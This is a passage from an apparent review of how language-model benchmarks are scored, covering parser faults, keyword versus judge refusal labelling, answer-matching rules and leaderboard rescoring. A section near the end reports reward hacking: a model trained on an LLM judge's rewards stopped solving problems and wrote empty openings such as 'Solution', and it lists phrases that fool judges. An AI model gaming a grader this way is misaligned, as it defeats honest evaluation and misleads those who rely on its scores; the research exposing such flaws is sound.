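### Why the robustness check missed it

Gringras found the fault by reading raw replies alongside their scores. His main statistical safeguard, a specification curve, did not reveal it. A specification curve repeats an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices to see whether the conclusion depends on any of them. His main curve had 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and ways of treating unreadable replies, and map-reduce lowered measured safety in all of them.

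All of those analyses use letters that the code has already extracted. If the code records the wrong letter, every combination contains the error, so the results can agree perfectly and still be wrong. The curve also covered only the main data, where the faulty scorer had never run. Such a curve would reveal a parser error only if the parser were one of the choices varied.

Reading the raw text exposed a second fault. The BBQ data file stores the answer options separately from the question, and the code that loaded it for the three frameworks left the options out. As a result, the models never chose "unknown" in any of the frameworks. Because "unknown" is the unbiased choice when a passage lacks the answer, the frameworks seemed to make the models much more biased.

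A better parser would not have fixed this, because the fault was in the prompt. Gringras had to read both the exact text sent to the models and their replies to find it. He also compared how many usable replies remained in each condition after parsing failures. He warns that both false results had plausible explanations and would have convinced anyone who looked only at the scores.

Map-reduce also loses answer options, but as a consequence of its design. Gringras recorded 150 runs and found option markers in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step. They appeared in none of the inputs to the first sub-question call, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. He then ran a version that gave the options to every call, on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus had 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Llama 4 had 158 safe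 answers when asked directly and 143 under map-reduce, with or without the options. Missing options therefore probably explain much of the drop in safe answers under map-reduce for some models, though the added text also changed the prompt in other ways.

### Refusals identified by keyword

Scoring XSTest and OR-Bench requires deciding whether each reply is a refusal. The registered plan for the study specified a judge, but an earlier version of the paper used a keyword rule instead. Such rules search for phrases like "I can't help with that". They can miss refusals that are worded unusually and count "I can't stress enough how simple this is" as a refusal. Gringras notes that they also tend to misclassify the long reasoning that scaffolds produce as partial compliance.

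He compared the keyword labels with the judge's on all 11,622 replies and found a kappa of 0.35. Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two methods agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random while keeping its own overall rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose each method labeled 30% of replies as refusals. They would agree by chance on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of replies, so a kappa of 0.35 would mean they agreed on about 73%.

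Kappa depends on how common each label is. With two labels, two labellers who agree on 88% of items have a kappa of 0.76 if both use each label half the time, but only 0.33 if both use one label 10% of the time.

Gringras reports what the change of scoring method did to five exploratory findings.

| Finding | Keyword rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
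| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek's "boundary softening" on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Intermediate calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |
| Types of safety behaviour across models | three distinct types | distinct on clear-cut requests only |

He concludes that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five findings. That count is fair, but the four errors are not equally serious. Only the DeepSeek result changes sign. The fall in agreement, which he also labels "reversed", disappears, and the last finding still holds in a narrower form.

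The keyword rule's errors were clearest in the leak rate. The rule flagged 160 of 407 intermediate calls, while the judge flagged only 18, so the judge rejected at least 142 of the rule's 160 flags (89%).

The first finding survived, but the difference between direct replies and map-reduce replies was larger under the keyword rule than under the judge. Equal error rates in both conditions would have made the difference smaller. If the judge was right, the rule's error rates must therefore have differed between the two conditions, and the finding survived by chance.

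The evidence that the judge was right comes from comparing its labels with those of other models. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with Gemini in 94.7% of 3,451 comparisons (kappa 0.86), some of which repeated a response. Agreement was slightly higher without Opus's own replies. In a smaller check, GPT-5.2 rescored about 50 replies from each benchmark and reached a kappa of 0.93 on BBQ but only 0.49 on XSTest and OR-Bench. That sample favoured long replies, which may be harder to label. Some of the disagreement between the keyword rule and the judge may therefore come from replies that are hard for anyone to classify. Gringras says blinded human scoring would be a stronger check.

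### Replies with no readable answer

For multiple-choice replies in which the parser found no answer, Gringras reported two scores, following conventions from clinical trials. The intention-to-treat score counts an unreadable reply as unsafe. The per-protocol score leaves it out. If u is the share of unreadable replies, the two are linked by a simple equation:

intention-to-treat score = (1 − u) × per-protocol score

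The two scores are nearly equal when u is small. A comparison between two conditions can still be misleading if u differs between them, as it did here.

| Model and scaffold | Unreadable when asked directly | Unreadable in the scaffold | Change in safety, unreadable counted as unsafe | Change in safety, unreadable excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 0.3% | 5.7% | −14.7 points | −10.7 points |
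| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 1.0% | 3.4% | −1.6 points | +0.6 points |
| Llama 4, ReAct | 1.7% | 0.1% | +3.0 points | +2.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, map-reduce | 3.2% | 1.1% | −23.1 points | −25.0 points |

The choice of whether to exclude unreadable replies accounts for 4 points of the reported fall for Opus and determines whether the scaffold seems to harm or help Gemini. Excluding them doesn't always make a scaffold look better. DeepSeek gave more unreadable replies when asked directly, so excluding them raised its direct score most and made the fall under map-reduce larger.

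Neither convention recovers the answers that the parser missed. Exclusion treats them as safe at the same rate as the readable ones, and the other convention treats them all as unsafe. The published percentages still bound the change in score. If every unreadable Opus reply under map-reduce had been safe, Opus would have scored 75.5%, which is 9 points below its lowest possible direct score of 84.5%. Its score therefore fell by at least 9 points, and possibly by as many as 15, whatever the unreadable replies contained. For Gemini under ReAct, the same calculation gives a change between −2.7 and +1.7 points, so the data do not show whether its score rose or fell.

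The test setup may also have caused some of Gemini's unreadable replies. The plan allowed 2,048 tokens (word fragments) for each reply in a scaffold, but a configuration error left the limit at 1,024. Gemini's multiple-choice replies were unreadable 3.0% of the time through one service, OpenRouter, and 0.6% of the time through each of two others. In the BBQ tests of ReAct that ran through OpenRouter, 11.3% of Gemini's final calls reached at least 1,000 tokens. A reply cut off at the limit may not include an answer, and counting it as unsafe lowers the model's safety score because of the evaluator's setting.

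The study followed the stricter convention for garbled multiple-choice replies, counting them as wrong, but it dropped 625 empty replies from the data, 519 of which had hit the output limit. Empty and garbled replies can have the same cause, so an evaluator who treats them differently should report the number of each.

The overall harm from map-reduce appears in all 18 combinations of these choices in the specification curve. Gringras built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, so the parsing rules may suit that model's outputs. Without Opus, the overall effect of map-reduce shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points.

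### Two formats with two scoring methods

One of the paper's main results comes from a test in which five models answered the same 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

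The question format changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led on multiple-choice questions, 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led on open-ended questions, 75.0% to 60.0%.

Each gap combines any change in what the model wrote with any difference between the two scoring methods, because code extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge labelled the open-ended ones. Gringras acknowledges this and describes the gaps as differences in measurement.

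Extraction failed on only 10 of the 2,200 multiple-choice records, so unreadable answers are not the explanation. The code counted five of those records, all from the sycophancy test, as safe, contrary to the rule for the main study, but they could change the sycophancy score by less than one point. A lenient judge is harder to rule out. If the judge were equally lenient on every benchmark, the open-ended MMLU score should also have risen, but it fell. However, the judge used separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on MMLU. An Opus agent audited 30 of the open-ended BBQ replies and found none that the judge had marked too leniently, but 30 replies are little evidence for a set of 2,200.

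Part of the MMLU gap also comes from questions that make no sense without their answer options. Removing three items whose wording referred to the options cut the gap on direct questions from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

### When the last letter mentioned wins

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, report a parser fault in the opposite direction from the one Gringras avoided with Llama 4. They fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek and prompted each one to end with a line stating its answer letter. Their scorer gave that line no priority and accepted the last option mentioned anywhere in the reply.

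The scorer took the last option letter in a reply as the model's answer. If a model replied "The answer is B. C ignores the second sentence, and so does A," the scorer recorded A, but a model that stopped after the first sentence got credit for B. The rule therefore penalised models that explained themselves after answering, and on one set of questions it gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points. In one of the paper's comparisons, a fine-tuned model wrote a median of 150 words of reasoning per question, compared with 1,010 for the original model.

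The false advantage was about 18 standard errors from zero, so it would have passed any significance test. Standard errors do not account for marking errors. The advantage disappeared when the scorer read the requested line first.

This scorer and the one Gringras used for Llama 4 both took the last match in the reply, but they differed in what they counted as a match. An explicit marker such as "Answer: (A)" usually comes at the end of the reasoning, while a bare letter can come from a remark about a rejected option.

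The corrected scorer still searches the rest of the reply if the requested answer line is missing, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos report how often that happens, which affects how some scores should be interpreted. On Greek maths questions, their fine-tuned Qwen model scored 83.3%, compared with 92.9% for the model it was built from, but it left out the answer line 18.2% of the time. Among replies that included the line, the fine-tuned model scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%. These scores may overstate the fine-tuned model's relative ability if it tended to omit the line on harder questions. Even so, much of the apparent loss seems to come from formatting errors rather than weaker mathematical ability.

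### Crediting the wrong answer

A harness can grade the wrong answer even when the parser extracts every answer correctly. This can happen with Best-of-N, in which a model writes several solutions and then picks the one it considers best. A simpler alternative is a majority vote, which takes the most common answer. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared the two methods on the same eight solutions per question, using three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, and reported correcting an error in the scoring of Best-of-N.

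In the corrected results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model with 3 billion parameters scored 52.0% when it picked an answer itself (Best-of-N) and 69.3% by majority vote. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 71.3% and 72.7%. A harness that credited Best-of-N with the majority answer would have overstated the smaller model's score by 17.3 points and hidden the paper's finding that small models choose badly among their own solutions. The error could have been detected, because the two methods would have had identical scores in every test.

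Mirzaei tested the grader before relying on it. For each of 1,819 questions, he created a reply that stated the right answer and varied its formatting in six ways, for example with extra spaces or a final full stop. The grader accepted every version. He concludes that any remaining failures in the experiment come from the models.

The test supports a weaker conclusion. Every artificial reply was correct, so the test could find missed matches but not false ones. It also checked the grader on single replies, so it could not detect a harness that passed the grader the wrong reply out of eight. The pronoun and last-letter faults each affected one style of reply much more than another, which contradicts Mirzaei's reason for the test, that a grading bug "depresses every method equally" and so a comparison does not reveal it.

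### Other checks that exposed faults

In tests by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, all 12 of their fine-tuned models seemed to lose about 3 points on commonsense questions. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, so the answer format had produced the apparent loss. But on logic questions, the letter-only format lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

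Another fault was found only when the scoring code was reread for use in training. In Greek, seventeen thousand five hundred is written "17.500" and three and a half is written "3,5". The code read the first as 17.5 and the second as 35. This affected only 5 of 1,100 maths answers, but tests written in English would not have caught it.

Stored replies helped them find a third problem. A new run of a model left out the requested answer line 1.1% of the time, compared with 24% earlier. They ran the current scorer on the old replies and got 24.1%, so the scorer had not caused the difference. The new replies were different because a default setting had switched off the model's reasoning. Without the old replies, they could not have determined whether the scorer or the model's output had changed.

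Parsing errors can also cause judges to score replies incorrectly. One fine-tuned model's replies began with a stray technical marker that the harness should have removed. A judge treated the marker as bad Greek and passed 23 of 58 replies. After the researchers removed the marker, the judge passed 40.

Mirzaei also stored every reply and rescored it from the raw text during the analysis, so a reader who distrusts the parser can substitute another. Testing such a parser properly requires both right and wrong replies, including some that begin with "I", reject an option by name after answering, or stop before reaching an answer.

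## Matching answers in several steps

A strict matcher can give good models low scores. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, added a benchmark called DROP to its public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In DROP, a model reads a paragraph and must count, sort or calculate to answer a question. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on the leaderboard's other tests. In a blog post also titled *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the company traced the low scores to two faults in the scoring.

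### Why "10" did not match "10"

The first fault was in normalisation. Suppose the reference answer is "10", and a model writes "10", leaves a blank line and then starts to imitate the next example in its prompt: "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The harness processed that reply as follows.

1. It split the reply at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. A line break is none of these, so "10", the blank line and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
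2. It deleted punctuation, which removed the colon.
3. It rewrote every piece that was a number as a decimal. The reference "10" became "10.0", but the reply's "10" still had "Passage" attached, so it did not count as a number and stayed as it was.
4. It tidied the remaining whitespace, which finally separated "10" from "passage", and compared the words of the reply with those of the reference.

The reply now contained "10" and the reference contained "10.0", so the two had no words in common and the correct answer scored zero. Tidying the whitespace before converting the numbers would have fixed the mismatch. Even then, ordinary F1 would have given the reply only 0.25, because only one of the seven words left in the reply was in the reference.

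The second fault, which produced the extra words, was that the harness ended each reply at the first full stop. A model that tried to write "12.25" was cut off after "12". A team from Zeno, which joined the investigation, examined five models and found that none had any correct decimal answers. When the answer contained no full stop, a model that copied the format of the prompt's examples went on to invent another passage and stopped only at the end of that passage's first sentence. Better models did this more often, so they lost more marks.

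Hugging Face tried to fix the scores by cutting the stored replies at the first line break and rescoring them. The DROP scores then correlated with the models' other scores, as expected. But rescoring could not restore digits that were missing because generation had stopped too early. In 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal and the reply had begun correctly before being cut off. The company estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples, and it removed DROP from the leaderboard instead.

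The faulty rules came from the official DROP code, which EleutherAI's harness followed very closely, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem.

### Rescoring 3,751 models

The same leaderboard later had a similar problem with MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult maths problems. Models had to end their responses with "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." The harness extracted the answer, converted it to a formula with SymPy, a symbolic maths library, and compared it with the reference. Some correct answers failed at each of these steps.

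| Stage | Example | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a marked box | The fixed sentence was missing |
| Conversion | 100% | SymPy could not read the percent sign |
| Comparison | 0.333333 against 1/3 | The rule made no allowance for rounding |
| Comparison | k = 1 against 1 | The rule treated an equation and a value as different |

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the results of replacing this matcher with a more flexible one, Math-Verify, and re-evaluating all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, models got credit for 61 more problems, which raised their scores by 4.66 percentage points, but the gains were very uneven. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. Those for the DeepSeek models almost tripled, largely because these models put their answers in boxes that the old matcher could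 not read. The top 20 for maths changed completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead. In the overall ranking, which also includes other tests, the top four stayed the same, but many models lower down moved by 200 places or more.

The old score had measured both maths ability and whether a model repeated a set phrase. Few users would expect a maths ranking to depend on the phrase, though some may care about it.

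Hugging Face says the listed problems are completely fixed, but it doesn't report how many wrong answers Math-Verify accepts. A more lenient matcher would raise scores even if some of the new matches were false. One row of its comparison shows Math-Verify extracting 4 from a reply whose boxed answer is 41, though that may be a typing error in the post. Checking a sample of the newly accepted answers by hand would have given an estimate of how many were wrong.

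### Six levels, from strict to loose

To miss fewer matches without accepting every reply, an evaluator can try a strict rule first and then looser ones. Each level below accepts some correct replies that the levels above it reject, and each can produce its own kind of error.

| Level | Correct reply it adds | Wrong reply it may let in |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "Nile" for "Nile" | Almost none, if the reference is right |
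| Normalised match | "The Nile." for "Nile" | "5" for "−5", if the harness deletes the minus sign |
| List of aliases | "Peking" for "Beijing" | Any wrong entry in the list |
| Whole-word match | "It is the Nile" for "Nile" | "The Congo, not the Nile" |
| Tolerance for numbers or spelling | "3.99" for "3.97" | "Austria" for "Australia" |
| Semantic judge | A paraphrase that shares no words with the reference | A reply that only sounds right |

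Whole-word matching is stricter than a substring check because it doesn't find "nile" in "juvenile" or "ten" in "often". It still accepts a response that negates the right answer, lists it among several candidates, or mentions the right name in a wrong claim.

The doctoral thesis *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) treats "the Great Britain" and "United Kingdom" as aliases for the same country. This works for most questions, but Great Britain does not include Northern Ireland, so a scorer using this alias would wrongly accept "Great Britain" as the answer to "Where is Belfast?" Attaching aliases to individual questions is safer than keeping one list for the whole benchmark.

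Tolerances for numbers have a similar problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, accept a number if its relative error is below 1%, where the relative error of a reply r against a reference a is

|r − a| / ((r + a) / 2)

This rule is sensible for a measured length but far too generous for a date. If the reference is 1975, the reply "1960" has a relative error of 0.76% and passes, as does any year within 19 years of 1975. The rule is too strict when the reference is zero. One of the questions printed in the paper has the reference "0 J/K", and every positive number, however small, has a relative error of 200% against zero. In that study, a language model applied the rule and may have sensibly been stricter with dates, whereas code would apply it literally.

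The usual way to handle spelling differences is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. Wang uses it to accept "Anna Comnena" for "Anna Komnene", which takes two changes. But "Austria" also becomes "Australia" in two changes, and "Iran" becomes "Iraq" in one, so any limit on the number of changes that accepts "Anna Comnena" also accepts both pairs of countries.

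Wang compared five ways of deciding whether a short reply meant the same as the reference. Every item ChatGPT put in the positive class belonged there (100% precision), but it missed about a third of the items that should have been there (65.5% recall). Edit distance had lower precision (72.6%) but higher recall (99.2%). A sentence transformer, a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings, did best on the two measures combined, with 78.2% precision and 97.9% recall. The version of ChatGPT tested dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges do much better.

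### Accepting on any match, or asking for confirmation

Having several levels leaves open how they should combine. Suppose three levels wrongly accept 1%, 3% and 5% of wrong answers, and a reply passes if any one of them accepts it. A wrong answer then fails only if all three reject it. If the levels make their errors independently, the combined false match rate is

1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.088, or 8.8%

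The alternative is to treat a loose match as a candidate that another check must confirm. If the loose level accepts 10% of wrong answers, the confirming judge accepts 20%, and their errors are independent, then both accept 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of wrong answers.

Both results assume independent errors, but the second depends on that assumption much more. In the first example, the combined rate is 5% if the three levels' errors overlap completely and 9% if they never overlap, so 8.8% is at worst a moderate overestimate. In the second example, the combined rate could be anything from 0% to 10%. It reaches 10% when the judge catches none of the wrong answers that the loose level accepts. Both might accept "The Congo, not the Nile", for example, since a careless judge may also look only for the name. An evaluator should therefore estimate the judge's error rate on wrong answers that the loose level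 has accepted, rather than on wrong answers in general.

Requiring confirmation also increases missed matches. Suppose the loose level rejects 5% of correct answers and the judge rejects 10%. If their errors are independent, a design that requires both to accept misses 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of correct answers, while a design that requires only one misses 0.5%. The false match rate is 2% when both must accept and 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 28% when one is enough. The measured scores also depend on how good the model is.

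| True score | Measured score if either check may accept | Measured score if both must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 63.8% | 43.8% |
| 90% | 92.4% | 77.2% |

Confirmation works much better for a weak model, which gives many wrong answers that could be accepted by mistake. The permissive design scores the strongest model here more accurately, because that model gives few wrong answers and many correct answers that confirmation could reject.

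Five invented replies to the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" show the same trade-off. The reference answer is "Mary Shelley". The string-matching levels allow whole-word matches and up to two spelling changes. The judge's verdicts are assumed, and one of them is wrong.

| Reply | Truly correct? | String levels | Judge | Either may accept | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley. | yes | accept | accept | correct | correct |
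| Mary Shelly | yes | accept | accept | correct | correct |
| Percy Shelley, not Mary Shelley | no | accept | reject | correct | wrong |
| The poet Percy Shelley's second wife | yes | reject | accept | correct | wrong |
| Let's solve this problem step by step. | no | reject | accept | correct | wrong |

Three of the five replies are correct, so the true score is 60%. The permissive design gives 100% because it makes two false matches, and the confirming design gives 40% because it misses one correct reply.

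### Rules first, then GPT-4o

Many evaluators compromise by using simple rules to score the clear cases and a judge to score the rest. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, describe such a procedure in full. To test whether prompting tricks, such as telling a model to think step by step, improve its reasoning, they ran six models on 750 tasks that they had checked by hand.

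The researchers prompted each model to put its final answer after four hash signs. Their code extracted the text after the hashes, or used the whole reply if the model omitted them. It then removed punctuation and accepted the answer if it matched the reference. For multiple-choice tasks, the code also checked whether the answer matched one of the wrong options, and for true-or-false tasks it treated variants such as "Yes" and "TRUE" as the same. If these rules couldn't classify an answer, the researchers used GPT-4o to judge it. They also double-checked the results by hand.

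Rules that can reject answers as well as accept them have an advantage here. If a model picks a wrong option, the procedure rejects it without sending it to a judge, which might mistakenly accept it.

The weak point is the instruction to GPT-4o, which told it to accept a reply if the correct response was "in essence occurring somewhere" in it. This is a substring check carried out by a language model. Read literally, it accepts "Percy Shelley, not Mary Shelley" when the correct answer is Mary Shelley. Extracting the final answer first makes such replies rarer, but when a model omitted the hash signs, GPT-4o received all of its reasoning, including any discarded answers.

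Vaugrante and colleagues tried other studies' scoring methods before building their own. They found that search patterns alone were usually too vague, that F1 marked correct replies as wrong because of their length, and that the task influenced judges' verdicts. Their procedure is sensible, but they give no error rates for it or for the other methods, so they don't show how well it works.

### Judges that see the reference answer

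In all of these designs, the judge ends up scoring most of the difficult replies. Chandak and colleagues distinguish between judging with and without a reference answer, which people often treat as the same task. A judge that has the reference only needs to recognise whether two answers mean the same thing, while a judge without it has to work out whether the reply is correct, which can be as hard as answering the question.

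They measured the difference with Scott's π. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects agreement for chance, but it computes chance agreement from the two labellers' average rates instead of their separate rates. The test used one model's answers to the hardest MATH problems, with Math-Verify's verdicts as the ground truth.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, given the reference answer | 0.98 |
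| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, given the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

About half of the answers were correct, so a π of 0.97 means agreement on roughly 98.5% of them and 0.72 means roughly 86%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters beat one with 671 billion because it was given the correct answer. Multiple choice did badly mostly because the model could pick the right option for problems it could not solve without seeing the options.

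Maths answers are easy to compare, so the researchers also hand-marked about 800 replies to questions from each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Judge models given the reference answer again agreed with people almost as well as two people agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. When frontier models judged without the reference answer, more than 80% of their errors were false matches.

The evidence covers a narrower range of questions than the benchmarks do. The comparison used only questions that both annotators thought had a single correct answer and made sense without their options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. This filtering removed more than half of the data and shifted the rest towards science and engineering. People also marked the replies by comparing them with the reference answer, since few could have solved the problems themselves. The study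 therefore shows that judges match answers much as people do, but if a reference answer was wrong, both would have marked replies against the wrong answer.

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could exploit the judge, for example by giving a vague reply or a list of answers. Their instructions allow a reply to contain "additional possible correct answers", as long as it covers everything in the reference. Depending on how the judge interprets this instruction, it might accept "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" when the reference answer is "Canberra".

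### Empty replies that judges accept

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe finding by accident that their judge was easy to cheat, even though it had the reference answers. They were training a model with rewards from the judge, Qwen2.5-72B. The model stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution", and the judge kept rewarding it.

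They then gave a range of judges ten replies that contained no answer, along with questions and reference answers from five test sets. Four of the replies were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the others were phrases such as "Thought process:" and the word for "solution" in several languages. Every acceptance was therefore a false match. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 70.5% of the questions in a set covering many subjects.

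| Judge | Highest acceptance rate on the many-subject set | Highest rate on any of the five sets | Kappa with human marks on ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.7% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.5% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Master-RM-7B, the repaired judge | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

GPT-4o and the repaired judge agree with people equally well, yet one of them accepted an empty phrase as correct for more than half of the problems in one set. The human comparison used 500 ordinary replies, which would rarely include an empty phrase or a lone colon. These results are also consistent with the near-perfect agreement in the other study, because a judge can grade the replies that models normally write very well and still fail badly on replies that almost nobody thought to test.

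The rates also vary a lot by test set. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as correct for 57.7% of the MATH problems, but on the many-subject questions its highest acceptance rate for any empty reply was 4.1%. These judges all date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

The effect on an ordinary benchmark depends on how often empty replies occur. They are more common than one might think, because a harness that stops at the first line break can cut a long solution down to its opening sentence. If that happened to 2% of replies and the judge accepted 70% of them, the score would include 1.4 percentage points from empty replies. The risk is greater when the judge's verdicts are used to train a model, because training pushes the model toward whatever replies the judge accepts.

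Zhao and colleagues tested three repairs. For the first, they had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it a wrong answer. They added these to 160,000 ordinary marked replies and trained new judges on the mixture. The smaller judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted the empty replies 0.1% of the time on average. The extra examples account for only part of the improvement, because an earlier judge, trained from the same base model on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, accepted 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model. The additions mainly helped in the worst cases, reducing the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

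The second repair removed the question from the judge's prompt. The third had the judge reason before deciding and used the majority of five verdicts. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for the ten empty replies.

| Test set | Standard prompt | Without the question | With reasoning and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| NaturalReasoning (open questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |
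| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |

Removing the question worked very well for maths but badly for open questions. It also matches the procedure of Vaugrante and colleagues, who left the question out of their prompt to GPT-4o. But outside maths a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers are equivalent, and Zhao and colleagues recommend removing it only for maths. Reasoning with a vote was unreliable. It worsened results on two sets, and for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B it raised the overall average from 12.6% to 40.4%.

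A simpler defence is to require a string or numeric match before using the judge. None of the ten empty replies contains a digit, so none could pass that step on a question with a numeric answer. However, the step would also reject correct paraphrases, which is the drawback worked out above.

Relying on rules alone is no better. On VerifyBench, a public test of matchers, Math-Verify labelled 66.95% of replies correctly and GPT-4o 94.15%. The comparison is a little unfair to Math-Verify because VerifyBench includes multiple-choice letters and ordinary text as well as maths. The result is a reason to check a sample of Math-Verify's labels for the MATH results by hand, but it doesn't show that Math-Verify was a poor source of truth for them.

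### More than right and wrong

Matchers sometimes disagree because they have to mark every reply as correct or incorrect. A reply may refuse to answer, give half of the answer, or give the right answer followed by something false. Evaluators can add separate classes for such replies.

The simplest addition is a class for replies that do not attempt an answer, as in OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), a set of short factual questions. Suppose two models each answer 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets the other 60 wrong, while the second gets 10 wrong and replies "I don't know" to the other 50. Both have an accuracy of 40%, but the second is right on 80% of the questions it attempts. SimpleQA also makes matching easier because, according to Chandak and colleagues, its creators asked for questions with "single, indisputable, short answers".

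*HalluScore* (2026) separates errors from hallucinations, which it defines as false or made-up answers that a model presents with confidence. People label every reply, and when the main answer is right, they also check for false or unsupported details around it. A cautious answer does not count as a hallucination, but one that relies on words such as "many people believe" does. This distinction is reasonable, because that phrase attributes a claim to others without expressing doubt, but would be hard to write as a string-matching rule.

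Another approach is to score coverage and truth separately. *CAPability*, a test of image captions, has a judge that checks only whether a caption mentions a given object. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that this measures coverage, and that using it to test for false claims would favour wordy models because they mention more objects. The paper uses this judge for recall and a different one for precision.

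The most detailed scheme comes from Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, who sort replies into eight classes. From best to worst, they are:

1. exact, equivalent in meaning, or correct but different from the reference (three classes of about equal rank)
2. correct with extra information that is true
3. partial
4. correct with extra information that is false or unsupported
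5. otherwise invalid
6. contradictory

If the task is to name three European cities, naming only two is a partial answer, and naming three plus a city in Asia is a correct answer with a false addition. The order of the categories is partly subjective, and the researchers say users may want to rank partial answers and true elaborations differently.

The CAP-Correctness dataset has 8,827 labelled replies. A pipeline built around a language model generated the replies and labels, and people relabelled 1,638 of the replies. The two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.78, which rose to 0.88 when disagreements between nearby classes counted for less. This means that many of the disagreements were between nearby classes. Finer classes tend to be harder to apply. *HIVE* (2026), which sorts wrong answers into types such as fabricated, incomplete and irrelevant, found that people agreed less on the type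 than on whether the answer was correct.

Yotkova and colleagues also propose a metric, CAP, meant to score replies in this order. It turns the question and the reference into one statement, and the question and the reply into another. A classifier then estimates whether each statement implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. For each direction, the score D is the probability of "implies" plus 0.3 times the probability of "neither", and

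CAP = 0.85 × D(reference to reply) + 0.15 × D(reply to reference)

On pairs of replies from different classes, CAP gave the better reply the higher score 77.7% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the best of the five older metrics in the main comparison and 50% expected from guessing. That comparison didn't include a language-model judge, so it doesn't show whether CAP would beat one.

The formula can score a partial answer above a complete one that adds correct detail, which reverses the researchers' own order. Suppose the classifier is perfectly certain and uses only the two statements. If the reference for France's capital is "Paris" and a model replies "Paris, which lies on the Seine", the reference does not imply the part about the river. D is therefore 0.3 in that direction and 1 in the other, and CAP is 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. "Paris, which lies on the Rhine" gets the same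 score, because the reference mentions no river. If the reference is "hydrogen and oxygen" and the reply is "hydrogen", the reference implies the reply but not the reverse, so CAP is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895.

Real classifiers encode some facts about the world and rarely give fully confident predictions, so their scores are less extreme. Still, of the six comparisons the researchers list, CAP did worst at telling true additions from false ones. It ranked the reply with the true addition higher 69.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for exact answers against invalid ones. A matcher that has only the reference answer has little information for judging what a reply adds to it.

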